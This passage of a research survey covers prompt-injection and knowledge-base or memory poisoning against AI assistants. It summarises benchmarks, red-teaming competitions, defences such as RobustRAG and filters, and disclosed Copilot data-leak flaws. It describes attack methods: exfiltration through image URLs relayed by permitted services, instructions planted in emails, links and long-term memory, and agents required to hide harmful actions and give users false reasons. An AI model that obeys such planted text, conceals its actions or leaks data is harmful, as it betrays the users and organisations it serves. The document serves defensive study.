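| Swap one medication for another | GPT-4 | 90.0% |
| Swap one product for another in an online shop | GPT-4 | 77.4% |
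| The same shopping task | GPT-4o | 98.9% |
| Change answers to multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 68.9% each |

The attack depends on all users sharing one memory. If the application keeps a separate memory for each user, the attacker must first take over someone else's account. Dong and colleagues point out that this is still easier than gaining control of the system, but it is much harder than typing a question.

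The memories in these tests also held only around 50 ordinary requests. In a smaller test, the researchers raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, and the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent. Questions about different patients look much alike, so genuine records probably crowded out the false ones. The rate for medications and shopping stayed above 80 percent. A company's memory might hold many thousands of records, so these results are a weak guide to how well the attack would work there.

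Xu and colleagues list a third attack of this kind, MemoryGraft, and recommend testing whether a planted record can trigger an action in a later session. A test that starts every trial with an empty memory would miss all three attacks.

### How closely the experiments resemble a company

It is realistic to assume that an attacker can add text to email and support tickets, since outsiders can send both. To edit the company wiki, an attacker needs a job at the company or a stolen account. If permission checks work, the easiest places to write to also reach the fewest people. A poisoned email affects only its recipients' searches, and a poisoned ticket affects staff who can search the ticket queue, while a poisoned wiki page can affect everyone. The help-desk attack would be easy for a customer if the assistant searches tickets whenever any employee asks a question, and much harder if it uses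 only the wiki.

A large knowledge base offers little protection against planted passages. Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on 21 million Wikipedia passages, and the success rate on Natural Questions was still 95 percent. A planted passage competes only with the few passages closest to the question. The number of genuine passages that answer the question matters more, and it can be small. For example, a company may have just one page about resetting passwords.

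More elaborate systems resisted the attack better than the basic pipeline. Self-RAG trains the model to judge whether retrieved text is useful, and CRAG adds a separate model to assess the quality of retrieved passages.

| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Self-RAG | 77% | 87% | 73% |
| CRAG | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| Agent | 72% | 58% | 52% |

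The agent probably did best because it writes its own search queries, which match the planted passages less closely than the original question does. Even so, the attack succeeded more than half the time on every question set.

Tests of a single component can greatly overstate how well an attack works. A planted passage containing only the question scored perfectly on the retrieval test but changed only 3 percent of answers. In Topic-FlipRAG, the edited documents rose in the rankings about half the time with one common retriever, but the answers shifted by only an eighth of the scale. For this reason, some benchmarks test complete applications. Xu and colleagues mention Rag 'n Roll, which does so for indirect prompt manipulation, but they found no common set-up for comparing studies fairly.

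None of these experiments used a real company's documents. Most of the questions had short, publicly known answers, and the researchers knew which answer was right. An employee who asks about an unfamiliar internal procedure is less likely to notice a false answer than someone who asks a general-knowledge question.

### Checking where text comes from

The most direct defence is to control what enters the knowledge base. A company could require the IT department to approve any page about passwords, or record who wrote each passage and use only certain writers' text to answer certain questions. Few researchers have studied defences at this stage. Xu and colleagues describe D-RAG, which distributes the records of origin and the access controls among several parties, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which uses cryptography to link each answer to its evidence.

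An attacker who knows about such a check will try to plant content through an approved source. A page edited from a stolen employee account and a false statement on Wikipedia both have valid records of origin. Like the integrity labels in FIDES, these checks do not establish whether a statement is true, but they considerably reduce the number of possible attackers. For example, if a system answers password questions only from the IT department's pages, a customer cannot supply the answer by filing a ticket.

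Records of origin also help after an attack. RAG-Forensics traces a wrong answer back to the passages responsible so that an administrator can delete them. However, someone must first notice that the answer is wrong. If the answer gives a false telephone number, this may happen only after an employee has called it.

### Filtering out suspicious passages

Many defences look for unusual passages. One common filter measures perplexity, on the theory that text written to fool a search engine reads unnaturally. It works poorly against PoisonedRAG, because a language model wrote the false statements and the rest of each passage is an ordinary question. Zou and colleagues found that a filter strict enough to catch most planted passages also rejected a large share of genuine ones. Gong and colleagues found the same problem with their edited documents. Removing exact duplicates had no effect on PoisonedRAG's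 success, because each planted passage was worded differently.

Re-ranking the search results with a second retrieval model weakened Topic-FlipRAG somewhat but did not stop it. The attackers had designed their text without access to either model, so using a model unfamiliar to them gave the defence no advantage.

Dong and colleagues tried using GPT-4o to screen requests before the agent stored them. They wrote one prompt describing the patient-swapping trick and another asking about any potential risk.

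| Requests screened | Attacks caught by the specific prompt | Attacks caught by the general prompt | Harmless requests flagged by the general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Medications | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific prompt failed when the attack changed form, which an adaptive attacker would try. The general prompt missed most attacks on two of the tasks and made the patient-records agent nearly unusable.

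Few defences have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work. Xu and colleagues single out two that have: RobustRAG and RAGShield, which compares numerical claims across sources and over time.

### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG, a defence that limits how much influence each retrieved passage has, since some may be malicious. The model answers the question several times, each time from one passage or a small group of passages instead of from all of them in one context, and RobustRAG then combines the answers.

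With multiple-choice questions, the system can simply count votes. Suppose ten passages normally answer a question about parental leave, and an attacker plants one more. It pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passage and leaves nine. If five of these say 16 weeks, two say 12 weeks and two do not help, the attacker can raise the vote for 12 weeks to three at most. The answer stays at 16 weeks whatever the planted passage says. In general, the result is certain if:

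votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > number of planted passages

Here the votes come only from the remaining genuine passages. If the attacker plants three passages, seven genuine ones are left. If four of those give 16 weeks and two give 12 weeks, the margin is two, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "16 weeks" and "sixteen weeks' leave" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then writes a final answer from the keywords alone. To prove that an answer is safe, the researchers separate the keywords that will always be kept from those the attacker could add or remove. They generate an answer for every possible combination of keywords and score the worst one. A second version adds up the probabilities that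 the separate runs give to each next token. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one passage has only a limited effect on the total.

Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test questions that the system answers correctly no matter what the attacker writes. With one malicious passage among ten, certified accuracy was 69 to 71 percent for multiple-choice questions. For short answers, it was 31 to 38 percent on RealtimeQA and 26 to 36 percent on Natural Questions. They used 100 questions from each set.

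RobustRAG's certified accuracy figures are much lower than its results against an actual attack. On RealtimeQA, an ordinary system running Mistral-7B answered 69 percent of questions correctly without an attack and 16 percent with one PoisonedRAG passage in the results. The keyword version of RobustRAG scored 71 percent without the attack and 72 percent with it, but its certified accuracy was 38 percent. The certified figure is a lower bound that holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence, so a new attack designed for RobustRAG could bring accuracy on those questions down towards 38 percent, but not below it.

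RobustRAG's guarantee holds only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. Certified accuracy dropped to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious. RobustRAG therefore offers no guarantee against the original PoisonedRAG attack, in which planted passages made up nearly everything the system retrieved. Retrieving more passages helps only until the attacker plants more. Zou and colleagues found that extra planted passages raised the attack's success rate again.

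This condition is easier to meet on the web, where many sites repeat the same fact, than inside a company. If only one page gives the help desk's number, a single planted passage is enough to produce a tie. RobustRAG also does poorly on questions that require combining facts from several passages, because each run sees only one passage or a small group. It took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system to answer.

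A company also cannot calculate the certificate for a live question, because the calculation requires the correct answer and passages known to be genuine. It can measure certified accuracy on test questions and then try to keep attackers in the minority. One way would be to count one vote per author instead of per passage, so that a customer who submits five tickets gets only one vote. This works only if the knowledge base records who wrote each passage and customers cannot open several accounts.

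## Agent benchmarks and red-teaming competitions that compare models

Most of the experiments so far kept the model fixed and changed the system around it. Researchers can also give several models the same scenario and count how often each one follows a planted instruction. In one public competition, attackers succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest.

### Two public competitions

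In 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a competition called Agent Red Teaming (ART). Participants launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, trying to make agents break rules that a company would care about, for example by revealing confidential data or making unauthorised payments. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) describes the benchmark built from these attacks as an industry standard. Gray Swan keeps most of the benchmark private, partly so that developers cannot tune their models to it.

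A later Gray Swan competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, focused on instructions hidden in data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

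The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools such as a mail client, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each began partway through an ordinary task. In one, a user has asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the assistant has opened the inbox. The participant fills a gap in a marketing email with text that must make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

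Dziemian and colleagues also required the attack to stay hidden, because users tend to read only an agent's final response and the full record of its tool calls is usually too long to check. In the email scenario, the assistant had to return a normal-looking summary with no hint of what it had done. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false reason for its action.

Two automatic judges decided whether an attack had worked. The tool judge was an ordinary program that checked whether the agent had taken the specified action, such as a particular tool call or command. The prompt judge was a language model that scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including concealment, and each score had to pass a threshold of 7. In 32 scenarios, an attack had to satisfy both judges. Seven others used only the tool judge, and two used only the prompt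 judge.

The concealment requirement makes the models look safer than a count of all harmful actions would. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and also satisfied the prompt judge in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied the judge in only 24 percent of the attempts where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2 percent of all attempts, four times its published rate. The higher rate is more relevant to a company worried about leaks, because if its assistant emails the salaries to an outsider, telling the HR officer afterwards does not undo the leak.

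Participants could read the whole conversation up to the planted text, knew the exact action they had to trigger, and saw the agent's response before trying again. A typical outsider, such as a customer who hides an instruction in a support ticket, usually has none of this information. However, the agent had only one turn to act, so participants could not build up an attack over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

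The rates also depend on how often participants asked for a verdict. They did so on only a quarter of their attempts, and 13 percent of those succeeded. The published rates are calculated over all attempts, including abandoned ones, so the ranking of the models is more informative than the percentages.

There are good reasons to trust the ranking. Anthropic proposed the competition and employees of several developers helped write the paper, but participants saw the models only under random false names. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers.

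The competition's organisers asked providers to switch off any filters they normally apply, and disabled extended reasoning in all but three models. Commercial products with filters and reasoning might have done better.

General ability explained little of the difference in how well models resisted attack. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, correlated only weakly with resistance, and with 13 models the correlation could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its ability, and the ART competition found the same.

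### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The table shows the attacks' success rates on some of these models.

| Model | Attacks that worked when rerun |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2 without extended reasoning | 35% |
| Kimi K2 with extended reasoning | 30% |
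| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

Attacks that had succeeded against a robust model often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. Of the 44 sampled attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, between 44 and 81 percent worked on each of the other models. Of the 276 that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, practically none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

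An attacker who finds an attack that works on the best model can therefore probably use it against a company that runs a weaker model. For the same reason, testers who try attacks that worked on weak models against a strong one will find few problems, even if the strong model has serious weaknesses.

Some attacks needed hardly any adaptation. One template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation and gives it a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with small changes in wording. Dziemian and colleagues take this as evidence of a common weakness in how models learn to follow instructions. Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so a single run is a poor test of whether a model resists a particular attack.

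### Testing the model apart from the agent

When a complete agent fails a test, the fault may lie in the model or in the software around it. The b3 benchmark, introduced in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), is meant to separate the two. A language model can be treated as keeping nothing between calls, so all its information about a task is in the context. A tester can therefore save the context at a dangerous moment and give it to any model without running the agent. In b3, a "threat snapshot" consists of this saved context, the attacker's goal and a way to score the result.

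For the company assistant, the saved context might contain the system prompt, the tool descriptions, an HR officer's request for a summary of today's tickets, and the tickets themselves. The test works like this:

poisoned context = saved context + attack

output = G(poisoned context)

score = how fully the output achieves the attacker's goal, from 0 to 1

If the attacker wants the assistant to search the salary files, the search never runs, and the score depends on whether the model outputs a request for it.

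The benchmark by Bazinska and colleagues covers ten applications, each with three levels of protection. The lowest has a system prompt with few security rules. The next has a more detailed prompt and, where relevant, more harmless data in the context. The third is the lowest level plus a check in which the same model also acts as a judge. Because standard lists of attacks are not tailored to a particular scenario, the researchers collected 194,331 different attacks through an online game. They tested 34 models. Models with better reasoning were more secure, but larger models were no more secure than smaller ones.

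Within a single family, larger models do seem more secure. In *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5's overall security score rose from 43.9 out of 100 for the 35-billion-parameter version to 57.2 for the 397-billion-parameter version. The two findings are compatible if differences in training between families are large enough to hide the effect of size.

The snapshot method makes comparisons fair because every model receives exactly the same text, and it takes less work because nobody has to build a working agent for each scenario. It also makes the cause of a failure fairly clear, although commercial models may still have their providers' filters switched on, which b3 counts as part of the model.

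However, the score leaves out the application's own safeguards, so a permission check on the salary files or a ban on outside email addresses would not change it. The method also assumes that the agent reaches the point where it can be attacked, but many of the planted instructions in Rashidi's experiment failed because the agent finished before reading them. Finally, stealing the salaries takes at least two steps, a search and an email. Bazinska and colleagues explain how to represent such an attack as a chain of snapshots, but b3 tests only single steps. b3 is therefore useful for choosing between models but poorly suited to judging a finished product.

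### The channel that carries the attack

LivePI tests a complete agent. Zhao and colleagues installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a server and gave it working test accounts for email and three chat services, along with a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They ran 169 attacks on the agent with each of five underlying models and checked for real effects, such as a sent email or a disabled firewall. The table shows the success rates.

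| Channel and number of attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All attacks (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

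The group chat results probably have more to do with OpenClaw than with the models. OpenClaw labels emails and web pages as tool results when it adds them to the context, but it labels group chat messages as coming from the user, whoever wrote them. A stranger's request to transfer money then looks like an instruction from the owner. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats, so correcting this label might protect OpenClaw users more than switching to a better model.

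However, Zhao and colleagues did not test a corrected label. They also worded the chat attacks differently from the other attacks, so the label may not be the whole explanation.

Models differed most when the planted text was in a local document, a to-do list whose items the user had asked the agent to complete in order. The text looked like part of the job, and GLM-5 carried it out half the time while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. GLM-5 was among the safer models on email, so a company that compared models only on email could choose badly for an assistant that works through shared documents.

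The four repository attacks used malicious code that runs when the agent installs or loads a package. They work even if the model follows no hidden instruction, so they are closer to ordinary malware. Four cases are also too few to give a reliable rate. The totals in the last row depend heavily on how many attacks Zhao and colleagues chose to run through each channel.

The framework, the software that runs the agent, can also change the results, so a model's score in one framework is a weak guide to how it will behave in another. Li and colleagues gave eight models the same tasks in three frameworks, OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw. The average security scores for the frameworks were between 50.4 and 52.3, but individual models' scores varied much more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 in OpenClaw and 43.8 in Hermes, while GLM-5 scored 62.3 in OpenClaw and 71.7 in Hermes. Part of DeepSeek's drop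 came from tasks it failed to finish because Hermes has stricter tool permissions.

The wording of an attack also affects how often it succeeds. Li and colleagues planted instructions in emails, files, web pages and other material for 181 tasks. When the planted text included a command to ignore earlier instructions, 0.6 percent of runs with Qwen3.5-397B ended in an unsafe outcome. When it was framed as an important message, 24.9 percent did. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rate rose from 7.2 to 39.2 percent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 1 percent with both wordings.

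GPT-5.4 did much worse when the malicious instruction was already in its memory. In 104 tasks of this kind, 38.5 percent of its runs ended in an unsafe outcome, compared with 3.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored every run, including its own, so its lead may be somewhat exaggerated. Still, GPT-5.4's results show that a model that resists malicious instructions in emails and web pages may follow similar instructions in its stored notes.

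### Results for newer models

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 11 open-weight models, including Reflection's own Beam. All of them ran in Mirror, Reflection's software for running Beam as an agent, on tasks from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

Each model ran once without a defence and once with a short policy in the developer's instructions. Under the policy, the agent must treat tool results as data and take instructions only from the user. Reflection includes this policy in Mirror, so the results with it are closer to what a customer would get. The table gives attack success rates for nine of the models, and the last column shows how many AgentDojo tasks each completed with no attack and no policy.

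| Model | AgentDojo, no policy | AgentDojo, policy | AgentDyn, no policy | AgentDyn, policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 92.8% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 87.6% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% | 89.7% |
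| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% | 75.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% | 83.5% |

Without the policy, attack success rates varied greatly between models, and several models resisted almost every attack. Adding the policy stopped most of the attacks that still succeeded, even against Inkling 1T. It slightly improved performance on ordinary tasks in some cases and slightly reduced it in others. Nemotron 3 Ultra also had low attack success rates, but it completed only 61 percent of the AgentDojo tasks and 22 percent of the AgentDyn tasks, so its low rates were partly a result of how little it did.

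These results are less useful for predicting what a determined attacker could do. Every attack used the same message, written as if it came from the user, which asked the agent to complete the attacker's goal first. The message is AgentDojo's standard attack, so developers may have trained their models to recognise it. Nobody adapted it to a particular model or to the policy, and Reflection cautions that a rate of zero means only that it observed no successes in these runs.

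The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's results against more persistent attackers. A Gray Swan test measured how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. The rate was 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8 percent for Fable 5, 2.6 percent for Mythos 5 and 2.0 percent for Opus 5. Attacks on a browser agent running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. The browser result is for Anthropic's own software, so a company that runs Opus 5 in a different browser agent cannot assume the same protection.

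Progress on one benchmark may not carry over to others. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result at the time on Gray Swan's injection benchmark but was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 across tests of malicious attacks on agents.

Developers report different details about their security tests, which makes their products hard to compare. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one gave results with safeguards on and off, and for different numbers of attempts, from 1 to 200. Without those details, a customer cannot tell whether a low attack success rate comes from the model, a filter around it, or too few attempts.

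### The case for training models to resist injection

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models are vulnerable because they give text from strangers the same priority as instructions from the developer. They trained models to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict. SecAlign, developed by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, uses pairs of responses to the same poisoned input to train a model to prefer the response that ignores the planted instruction.

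The main advantage of this approach is that the agent stays useful, because it can read untrusted text and act on what it learns without a complete plan in advance or a label on every piece of data. In Reflection's AgentDojo test without the policy, Kimi K3 completed 91.9 percent of tasks under attack, and no attack succeeded. Agent designs with formal guarantees have so far failed to complete a much larger share of tasks. A resistant model also offers some protection where an administrator has forgotten to write a rule, as with OpenClaw's shared documents.

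Developers can also improve a model by studying the attacks that succeeded against it. Gray Swan gave each developer involved in the Arena the attacks on its own models, and Anthropic uses outside red teams, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty to find more. Newer versions have often resisted attacks much better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. In Reflection's AgentDojo test, the attack success rate fell from 17.9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash to zero for V4.1 Flash. Neither comparison isolates the effect of security training, since much else may have changed between versions.

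Training a model to resist prompt injection does not always make it robust. The Arena included SecAlign-70B, a Meta model trained with the SecAlign method. Dziemian and colleagues place it among the open models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families.

The main objection to relying on training is that a persistent attacker can still succeed even when few attempts work. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 percent of attempts in the Arena, but participants eventually beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues add that even a small success rate can matter because a deployed agent may read thousands of outside texts a day.

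Reflection also had Gray Swan test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. In four areas, including indirect prompt injection, single attempts rarely worked, but Shade could still find a successful attack in most scenarios if it kept trying. Gray Swan ran the injection tests in different software from Mirror, so the results are not directly comparable with Beam's low rates against the fixed message.

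Tests of jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its rules, provide similar evidence. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, where the attack success rate rose from 4.3 percent to 78.5 percent when the attacker could continue over several turns. Someone who plants text in a document usually cannot hold such a conversation with the agent, but can plant many documents.

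The Decoder reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training needs to be combined with systems that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling it.

Zhao and colleagues tested a fairly simple defense in LivePI. A filter searched incoming text for suspicious phrases, and fixed rules then allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person for approval. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2 percent to zero. In separate ordinary tasks, the rules sent 8 of 899 tool calls for approval and blocked one.

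The researchers wrote seven of the rules for the resources that their own attacks targeted, such as the wallet, which makes the result of zero less impressive. A company would need to write rules for its own data and tools.

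## Data-leak vulnerabilities reported in deployed products

Security researchers regularly find ways to leak data from AI assistants that organisations already use. They usually report the flaw privately to the vendor, wait for a fix and then publish their findings. These reports lack the controls of a benchmark, but they cover real products with the vendor's safeguards in place. Between June 2025 and December 2026, two research teams published five attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants, and Microsoft has fixed the flaws behind all five.

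The cases can be compared by where the hostile text entered, what the assistant could read, how the data left, and what the vendor changed. It also matters which Copilot the researchers attacked, because two separate products share the name. Microsoft 365 Copilot is for organisations and searches an employee's work mail, files and chats. Copilot Personal is for consumers and can read a user's past Copilot chats and any accounts they have connected, such as Gmail.

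| Attack | Product | Where the hostile text entered | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image request relayed by Microsoft Teams |
| Reprompt, January 2026 | Copilot Personal | Link | Exchange with the attacker's server |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link | Image request relayed by Bing |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Copilot Personal | Link or web page | Copilot's feature for reading web pages |
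| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image request relayed by Bing, generated files, code sandbox |

No public evidence links any of the five vulnerabilities to a real theft, though theft can be ruled out more confidently for some than for others.

### EchoLeak and the permitted relay

Aim Labs, then the research group of the security company Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison (2025). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, by the group's head, Ravia (2025), describes an attack that began with an email to an employee, which anyone could send.

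"Zero-click" means the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything in it. The hidden instructions took effect only when she asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that covered several common workplace topics, so that different chunks matched different questions. PoisonedRAG's retrieval condition therefore applied to a commercial product as well.

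Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, OneDrive and Teams chats, as well as the company's SharePoint sites. Anything that reached the model's context could leak, including earlier messages in the same conversation.

Microsoft had put several safeguards in the way, and the attack got past each of them:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections. It missed this email, which read like ordinary instructions to a colleague.
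- The application removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it failed to recognise some ways of writing a link or an image.
- A content security policy, which is a list of the sites from which a web page may load material, stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly. The list included Microsoft's own services, and one belonging to Teams would fetch an outside address for whoever asked.
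- Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, but the email could persuade it to leave this one out.

The stolen data travelled inside the address of an image, which the browser tried to load automatically:

browser → permitted Microsoft service → attacker's server

The policy checked only the first arrow. The second request came from Microsoft's servers, where the browser's rules do not apply.

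Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside an organisation makes the model use data from inside it. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. Confidentiality labels like those in FIDES could block the leak, but only if the application treated loading an image as a way of sending data, which a developer could easily overlook.

Microsoft rolled out a fix and, according to Ravia, confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Ravia also writes that, as far as the group knew, customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. Aim Security was selling a product to block such attacks at the time, which is a reason for caution about its broader claims. Microsoft's fix does support the central finding.

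### Links that start a prompt

Varonis, a data security company, reported the next three attacks. In each, the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft website, and Copilot treated extra text in the web address as a request from the user.

With a link, unlike with an instruction hidden in an email, the application can pass a stranger's text to the model as the user's own request. Training the model to distrust commands in retrieved documents does little good in that case, because the model is supposed to follow the user. OpenClaw made a similar mistake with group chat messages. Only the application can distinguish a request the user typed from one a link supplied.

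Reprompt was the earliest of the three. Taler (2026) reports in *Reprompt* that Varonis first discovered it in Copilot Personal, and The Hacker News adds that it did not affect organisations using Microsoft 365 Copilot. After the user clicked a link, Copilot exchanged messages with the attacker's server, which could request more information based on what it had already received. Inspecting the original link therefore would not have revealed what the attacker was after. Copilot's safeguard against leaks covered only the initial request.

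Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that researchers demonstrating the attack took the target's name, location and details of events mentioned in past chats. The attack kept running after the user closed the chat window. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Only the researchers are known to have exploited it.

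Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that uses the same kind of link against the enterprise product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw is in the search page, where an employee's permissions can give access to email, calendars, SharePoint documents and OneDrive files. In the demonstration, the attacker obtained the subject line of an email, which can be sensitive because many services put login codes there.

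The attack combined three weaknesses. First, the link could start a search without the employee typing anything. Second, the application converted images in the answer to harmless text only after the model had finished writing, when the browser had already loaded the image. Third, the browser was allowed to contact Bing, whose image search would fetch an outside address, as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

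Varonis says the attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped it. This makes a quick fix possible, but that fix can leave the other two in the product, where a different attack could use them. Varonis recommends sanitising each piece of an answer before the browser displays it. It also advises organisations to review every permitted site that fetches user-supplied URLs.

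Microsoft patched SearchLeak in June 2026. Varonis mentions no use of the flaw by criminals, but does not say whether anyone looked for it.

### CoSnitch and lasting instructions

*CoSnitch* (2026) describes how Varonis found its third flaw partly by questioning Copilot Personal. The researchers asked why a link could not run a prompt automatically. Copilot's explanation of the protections included an undocumented setting that was supposed to be disabled, but the setting worked when the researchers tried it.

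If a user clicked the attacker's link, the attacker could use every account connected to Copilot. In tests, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email containing a password. It then used its ordinary web-reading feature to send the text out, by requesting a web address that contained it. To monitoring software, the request looked like any other Copilot page visit.

A second route needed no special link. If the user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page could make Copilot save an instruction to its long-term memory. The instruction then applied in every later conversation until the user found and deleted it. Changing a password or replacing a laptop did not remove it, because the memory was tied to the Copilot account.

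CoSnitch affected the consumer product, but Varonis presents it as a danger to businesses too. An employee who connects a work account to a personal assistant gives that assistant access to company data, perhaps without the IT department knowing.

Microsoft received the report in December 2025 and released its patch in August 2026. It made the fix on its own servers, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that the details are not public. TechRadar speculates that Microsoft may have told Copilot to stop explaining its safeguards. That alone would have been a poor fix, since the setting would still have worked for anyone who already knew about it. Varonis saw no evidence of criminal use.

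### ReLeak and three ways out

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. In December 2026, the team published ReLeak, a set of three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, which makes finding such attacks much less laborious.

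All three attacks, like EchoLeak, started with an email that Copilot processed during a normal request. Microsoft's injection filter again failed to stop the email, and Copilot could then retrieve anything the employee was allowed to see. The attacks differed in how they got the data out.

| Output channel | What failed | Date of Microsoft's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox | Python code reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated | September 17 |
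| Generated files | Microsoft's background software contacted addresses inside files that Copilot had created | November 11 |
| Images in answers | Bing fetched an image address that contained confidential data | November 15 |

The three channels worked independently, so an attacker who knew all of them could have switched to another when Microsoft closed the first. Two stayed open for almost eight weeks after the sandbox patch. Microsoft patched the last one 109 days after July 29, the date that Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* gives for Cato's earliest report.

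Watching the chat window is not enough to catch every leak, because Copilot could also leak data through the files it generated. It could hide data in a web address inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file, and Microsoft's systems would contact that address while processing the file. According to Punto Informatico, this could happen even after the conversation had ended.

The sandbox flaw allowed outgoing traffic, although Microsoft stated in its documentation that the environment blocked it. A customer who relied on that statement when deciding what Copilot could safely read would have misjudged the risk.

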